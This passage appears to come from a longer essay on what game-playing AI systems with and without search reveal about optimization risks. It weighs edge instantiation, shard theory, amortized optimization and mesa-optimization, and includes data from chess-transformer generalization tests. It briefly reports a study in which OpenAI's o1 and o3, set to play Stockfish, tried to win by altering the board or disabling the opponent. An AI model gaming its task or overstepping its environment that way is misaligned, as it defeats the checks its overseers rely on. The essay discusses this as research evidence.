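The Connect Four figures somewhat overstate the program's errors. The solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so a move that wins more slowly counts as an error even though AlphaZero's objective treats the two wins as equal. The Chomp figures don't have this problem because the solver there checks only whether a move wins. On both rectangular boards, the standard program made an error on its first move in every game.

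AlphaZero played perfectly on square Chomp boards in the games that Kong and colleagues show. The first player can win on these boards by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. AlphaZero followed this strategy. No such simple rule is known for the rectangular boards, where its moves became reliably correct only after much of the board was gone. At that stage, a search can reach the end of the game and use actual results instead of the network's estimates.

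Self-play can also give the value head wrong training labels. In the standard Connect Four games, the player to move was theoretically lost in 814 positions but won from 117 of them (14.4%) because the opponent failed to take advantage. Training would label those 117 positions as wins. Cleaner labels don't explain why the solver-trained program played better, however, because its rate of such wins was slightly higher, at 17.4%.

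Each Chomp program trained on only about 7,000 self-play games, compared with 4.9 million in AlphaGo Zero's first run. Jones's best Hex players, which trained for longer, matched a perfect program on a 9-by-9 board. Kong and colleagues also did not vary the amount of search, so some of these errors might disappear with more training or more search.

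## What the contrast says about optimization in trained systems

In Connect Four and Chomp, a solver can show exactly which moves were wrong. No solver exists for most of the tasks people want AI systems to do, so predictions about those systems rely on general claims about optimization. Some researchers argue that a strong optimizer will tend to find solutions its designers would reject. Others answer that trained networks mostly don't optimize in that way. Researchers can check parts of both arguments using a program that can play with or without search.

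### Why the top-scoring solution tends to be extreme

The entry *edge instantiation*, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that for most goals people might try to write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution lies at an edge of the space of possible solutions and looks bizarre to the people who set the goal. Part of the reasoning comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the features left out of the goal to extreme values.

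Yudkowsky's example is an early proposal to give an AI the goal of making people smile, which it would learn from pictures of smiling faces. The score rises with the number of faces regardless of their size, and more faces fit if they are smaller, so a universe full of microscopic smiling faces would score highest. This goal has its maximum at a particular extreme, whereas a merely ambiguous goal could go wrong in many directions.

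Simple repairs tend to move the extreme somewhere else. If the designers forbid the agent with the cauldron to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it can build other machines that carry the water. If they make the score 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise, it can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by refilling the cauldron repeatedly in case something goes wrong. If they accept any plan with a 99.9% chance of success, a plan that causes a flood still passes, and some other step in the agent's planning may favor it. Yudkowsky hypothesizes that this problem is real in advanced systems and survives simple repairs, but he doesn't claim that it has no solution.

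AlphaGo's objective has the same form as the second repair and leaves out the margin of victory. The resulting slack play is probably the closest thing to edge instantiation in ordinary games, and it is mild because only the result counts.

The entry also warns that an agent may look normal while it can consider only a few strategies, then become extreme once it can consider more. Adding visits is a small version of that change, since it lets the search consider moves that the policy rated as unlikely.

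### Learned tendencies in place of a maximizer

The reply is that this argument describes a system that ranks possible plans by some score and carries out the top one, and training need not produce such a system. Reward adjusts the network's weights during training. Afterwards, those weights determine what the network does in each situation, even if another action would earn more reward. According to shard theory, which develops this view, a trained agent has many learned tendencies. Each becomes active in certain contexts, and together they shape which plans the agent comes up with and which it drops.

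Someone choosing between three hiking trails may choose badly, but they don't search every conceivable outing for the one they would rate highest. A system built to maximize an evaluator's score has a reason to search that widely, and to find every flaw in the evaluator. In the earlier model of random errors, the best-looking of three equally good options seems 0.85 standard deviations too good on average, and the best-looking of a million seems 4.9 too good. Supporters of the reply conclude that the extreme errors come from maximizing over a huge space of plans, and that capable agents can avoid doing this.

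*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* makes the same distinction. A direct optimizer works out the best response to each new situation, and MCTS is the standard example. An amortized optimizer, such as a raw policy, learns a mapping from situations to solutions during training and then applies it. With unlimited computation, the direct optimizer finds the optimal solution, while the amortized one finds the best possible summary of the solutions in its training data.

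The essay therefore attributes different risks to the two kinds of system. Given enough computation, a planner's behavior can move arbitrarily far from anything it did before. An amortized system should stay near the behavior that its data made likely, so the main danger is that it generalizes badly. The essay associates the classic arguments about AI risk with direct optimizers and shard theory with amortized ones. It predicts, with stated uncertainty, that advanced AI will combine the two and rely mostly on amortization.

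Leela's missed mates partly support the reply. The policy head was trained to reproduce the results of searches that find such mates, but it plays a safe move instead, so the training did not make it reproduce those results reliably.

### Answers to the reply

One answer is that removing the evaluator doesn't remove the error. A system that reliably does difficult things must have gone through strong selection of some kind, and if training gives a capable agent slightly wrong tendencies, it will act on those just as effectively. KataGo's raw policy doesn't maximize a score when it plays, yet the cyclic attack beats it every time. Supporters of the reply can respond that a flawed tendency does less harm than a flawed evaluator, because no process inside the agent searches for the flaw. That seems right in ordinary games, since KataGo's misjudgment of rings did little visible damage until an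 opponent trained to find it.

Another answer is that comparing a few plans is safe only if whatever proposed them was safe. In AlphaZero, the proposals come from a policy head trained on the results of earlier searches.

Training can also produce search where nobody programmed it, so a system without a hand-written search may still be searching. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls the formation of an optimizer inside a trained network mesa-optimization. It considers a powerful one unlikely within a single pass, because the pass has a fixed length and tree search needs repeated, branching steps. The limited look-ahead in Leela's policy fits this view. An optimizer could form more easily across several passes if each can read what the earlier ones wrote, as when a language model writes out its reasoning. This fits the language models that write out a search before choosing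 a chess move.

Developers may add search or reinforcement learning because they work. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an essay from February 2026, recognizes only two practical explanations for an AI's impressive feats: consequentialism, in which the system searches for actions that bring about the outcomes it aims at, and imitation of skilled humans. The essay expects consequentialist systems to be ruthless by default, but not systems that imitate people, because most of those people aren't ruthless. It predicts that developers who want AI to go far beyond human knowledge will end up with consequentialism, either through a new design or by modifying language models. A commenter objects that a system built on human imitation might keep human-like goals as reinforcement learning makes it more capable.

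Jacob and colleagues' chess searches are a small test of that objection. They made a human-trained network much stronger while keeping its play close to human habits, but someone had to choose the setting that kept it close. A self-play policy without search fits neither of the essay's categories well, because it imitates a search that no human performed.

### Chess programs as evidence on both sides

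Chess programs appear in this debate mainly as examples of systems with goals. An earlier essay, *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, argues that a program that wins however its opponent moves is steering the board toward checkmate, as though checkmate were its goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction, uses Stockfish to make the same point in *The Problem* (2025). MIRI describes Stockfish as pursuing victory relentlessly, changing its plans at once when blocked, and anticipating obstacles far ahead. It expects any AI that can complete long and difficult projects to need the same disposition.

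*Chess bots do not have goals* disputes the example. A chess program doesn't object when its opponent makes an illegal move, look for more games to win, or bait weak players into mistakes. "Trying to win" predicts its choices among legal chess moves well, but predicts almost nothing about its behavior in the wider world. Many different goals would produce the same chess moves, and nothing in training favored the one that extends beyond the board.

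A MIRI staff member replied in the comments that the passage was only meant to show that a program can pursue one end coherently over many moves. On this account, chess programs are safe because they have so few possible outputs that people could list and check them in advance, not because they lack goals. The two sides agree about what Stockfish does but not about what to call it. General-purpose models have more options. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* describes how OpenAI's o1, set to play against Stockfish, tried to win by altering the board or disabling its opponent, and reports a larger effect in the later model o3.

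Neither side distinguishes the program's search from its learned judgment, but doing so weakens MIRI's example as evidence about trained networks. Stockfish's search is hand-written, and programs that play without search pursue a win much less relentlessly. Ruoss and colleagues' network sometimes switched between winning plans until the game was drawn, and Leela's policy network misses forced mates. In chess, much of the single-mindedness that MIRI describes comes from checking the consequences of moves during play.

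### Where the analogy breaks down

The rules of chess and Go define exactly which final positions are wins, so a bizarre move that wins is a success and not a misreading of the goal. In the cauldron story, the written goal is wrong, and the agent would flood the building even if it predicted every consequence perfectly. In a game, the proxy is the value head's estimate, which can be wrong about who will win. Search that reaches the end of the game replaces this estimate with the true result. An agent told to make people happy has no such final check, because however far ahead it looks, it must score the outcomes with the same flawed measure. Board games can therefore show how search handles prediction errors, but they reveal much less about badly chosen goals.

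Board games also limit the possible actions. The most extreme thing a Go program can do, however hard it searches, is place a stone on one of 361 points. Edge instantiation depends on solutions that nobody had in mind, and a board game leaves little room for them. That strong search is harmless in chess is therefore only weak evidence about strong search elsewhere.

The raw policy is also a product of optimization, because it learned from search. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) isolates this effect in small AlphaZero-style networks for Go and Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row. Some of the networks trained with a search that steered visits toward tactical moves. Afterwards, the guided Go networks proposed captures and rescues on their own, and search merely confirmed them. A Go network trained without this steering found the right answer in 0.6% of the test positions,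 but in 99.4% once the steering was switched on, so the positions were solvable. Turning on the steering raised the share of visits to tactical moves by 71.4 percentage points for the unguided network and 47.5 points for a guided one, which already sent some visits there.

The Go networks in that experiment played only about 1,300 training games, so the size of the effect may not carry over to strong programs. Its direction probably does, because in both cases the policy is trained to match the search's visit counts. A strange move from a raw policy may result from searches done during training. A policy that behaves normally also doesn't show how a network trained without search would behave. Maia is better evidence of that, although the people it learned from had calculated too.

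Search also makes a program stronger, and a move may look odd because the player is good, which complicates any comparison of how oddly programs play with and without search. Comparing players of similar strength would help. For example, the raw Chessformer policy rated within about 100 Elo of AlphaZero with 400 visits. If AlphaZero still made many more moves to which Maia assigns low probability, greater skill would be a poor explanation. These two networks also differ in design and training, so a better test would compare a large network playing without search to a smaller one from the same family playing with it.

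The adversarial policies' high win rates in Go depend on steering the game toward the victim's mistakes. Most settings have no such attacker, so those win rates are a poor guide to how often errors would matter there. Fluri and colleagues' consistency checks on ordinary positions are a better guide, and they found few large failures. But an opponent also punishes mistakes, so self-play provides regular corrections. A system that plans a factory or a research program may face no attacker, but it may also get no prompt correction, and its own search can still select plans that it overrates.

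### Signs that separate the modes

These limits suggest testing for search by what a system does when conditions change rather than by how strange its behavior looks. The table lists four such tests and the result each mode should produce in its pure form.

| Test | Learned tendencies | Search for high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a good option that the prior rates as unlikely | Rarely chosen | Chosen if its estimated value is high enough |
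| Allow more computation per decision | No way to use it | Better play, further from the prior |
| Add an error to the evaluator after training | No change | Choices follow the error |
| Change the goal | Old habits continue | Choices change at once |

For the first test, researchers can divide how often a system picks an option by the probability its prior assigns to that option. A player that samples from its raw policy has a ratio of 1 for every move. A long search can raise the ratio far above 1, as it did for the unlikely move C in the earlier three-move example. Outside board games, the prior is difficult to obtain, though a language model's first answer, given without reasoning, might serve as a rough substitute.

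Gains from extra computation are easier to observe. Search plays better with more time, while a policy head playing alone can't use it. How quickly the gains diminish is less informative. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* associates sharply diminishing returns with amortized systems, but Braun's gains from search also shrank with each tenfold increase. A gain also doesn't prove that the system is ranking options by score, since a network that writes out its working may be completing a learned procedure that needs several steps.

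Sensitivity to the evaluator is the most direct of the four because it tests whether an estimate drives the choice. In the same example, when the evaluator badly overrated C, C became the search's top choice after only 100 visits, but the raw policy would still give it 1%. If the error is present during self-play, however, the policy learns it too, through the search's visit counts. The test also needs an error that only the evaluator has, so it could not have separated KataGo's two modes on the cyclic positions, where the policy and value head are both wrong.

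### Playing under altered rules and goals

Changing the goal should quickly distinguish play with search from play by the raw policy network. When a user turns on KataGo's score term, the search starts counting points it previously ignored, though the network's weights stay the same. The policy head can respond to a change only if it receives that change as an input it was trained on, such as the scoring rules.

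*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* goes further by testing a searchless network on games it never trained on. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's best move in about 525 million positions. They first removed positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on same-colored squares. The network sees only the current board, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal move.

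| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-color bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with 3 to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

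The network's ability to move legally carried over to unfamiliar positions better than its ability to choose good moves. In the unfamiliar puzzles, its only illegal moves came from moving a pinned piece, one that must stay put to shield its king. This happened in 4 of the 342 puzzles with a pinned piece. On the artificial boards, many of which could never occur in a game, it moved legally nine times out of ten but almost never found Stockfish's move.

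Agreement with Stockfish is a rough measure because it depends on how many good moves a position has. A puzzle usually has one. Chess960 keeps the normal goal of chess but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, and its starting positions have about a dozen sensible first moves. The network's 22.7% agreement is well above the roughly 8% expected from choosing randomly among those moves.

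The network's choice of first moves still looks like habit. It made one of the same two moves in 72% of the Chess960 starting positions, pushing either the queen's pawn or the pawn beside it on the queen's side two squares. Stockfish chose one of those moves in 28% of the positions, and in the rest it played many different moves depending on the arrangement of the pieces.

This weakens the network's play over whole games. It played tournaments against five versions of Stockfish, weakened to skill levels 0 to 4 out of 20. In standard chess it scored 61% and finished third of six, just behind level 3. In Chess960 it scored 36% and finished fifth, ahead of level 0 only. Relative to the same Stockfish levels, the change of starting position lowered its rating by about 240 Elo, even though full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for each side.

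On Lichess the difference disappeared, with ratings of 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and memorized openings, which they can't use in Chess960, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games. The ratings are hard to compare, however, because the network's opponents averaged 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960, and people played 14% of the standard games and 57% of the Chess960 games.

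Horde changes the goal of chess. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network moved legally 96% of the time but finished last, behind all five levels of Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish that supports chess variants. It won 31 of 250 games as White. The paper's text lists 76 wins as Black, but its results table lists 45, and 76 is the total for both colors.

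The network's better result as Black, where the goal is new, provides little evidence that it adapted to that goal. Mészáros and colleagues interpret this result as a sign that the network had learned that capturing is good. But capturing is also good in ordinary chess, so habits learned there would produce the same moves. Black also had an advantage when the network wasn't playing, winning 61% of the games between the Fairy-Stockfish versions.

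These tournaments compare different programs, so they can't show how much search would have helped this particular network. Search also doesn't adapt to new rules by itself. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde, because its goal is checkmate and White has no king, so the researchers had to use a program with the new rules built in. A hybrid such as Leela would adapt only partly if its search were given the rules of Horde. It would score finished games correctly, but its value head would still evaluate unfinished games as ordinary chess.
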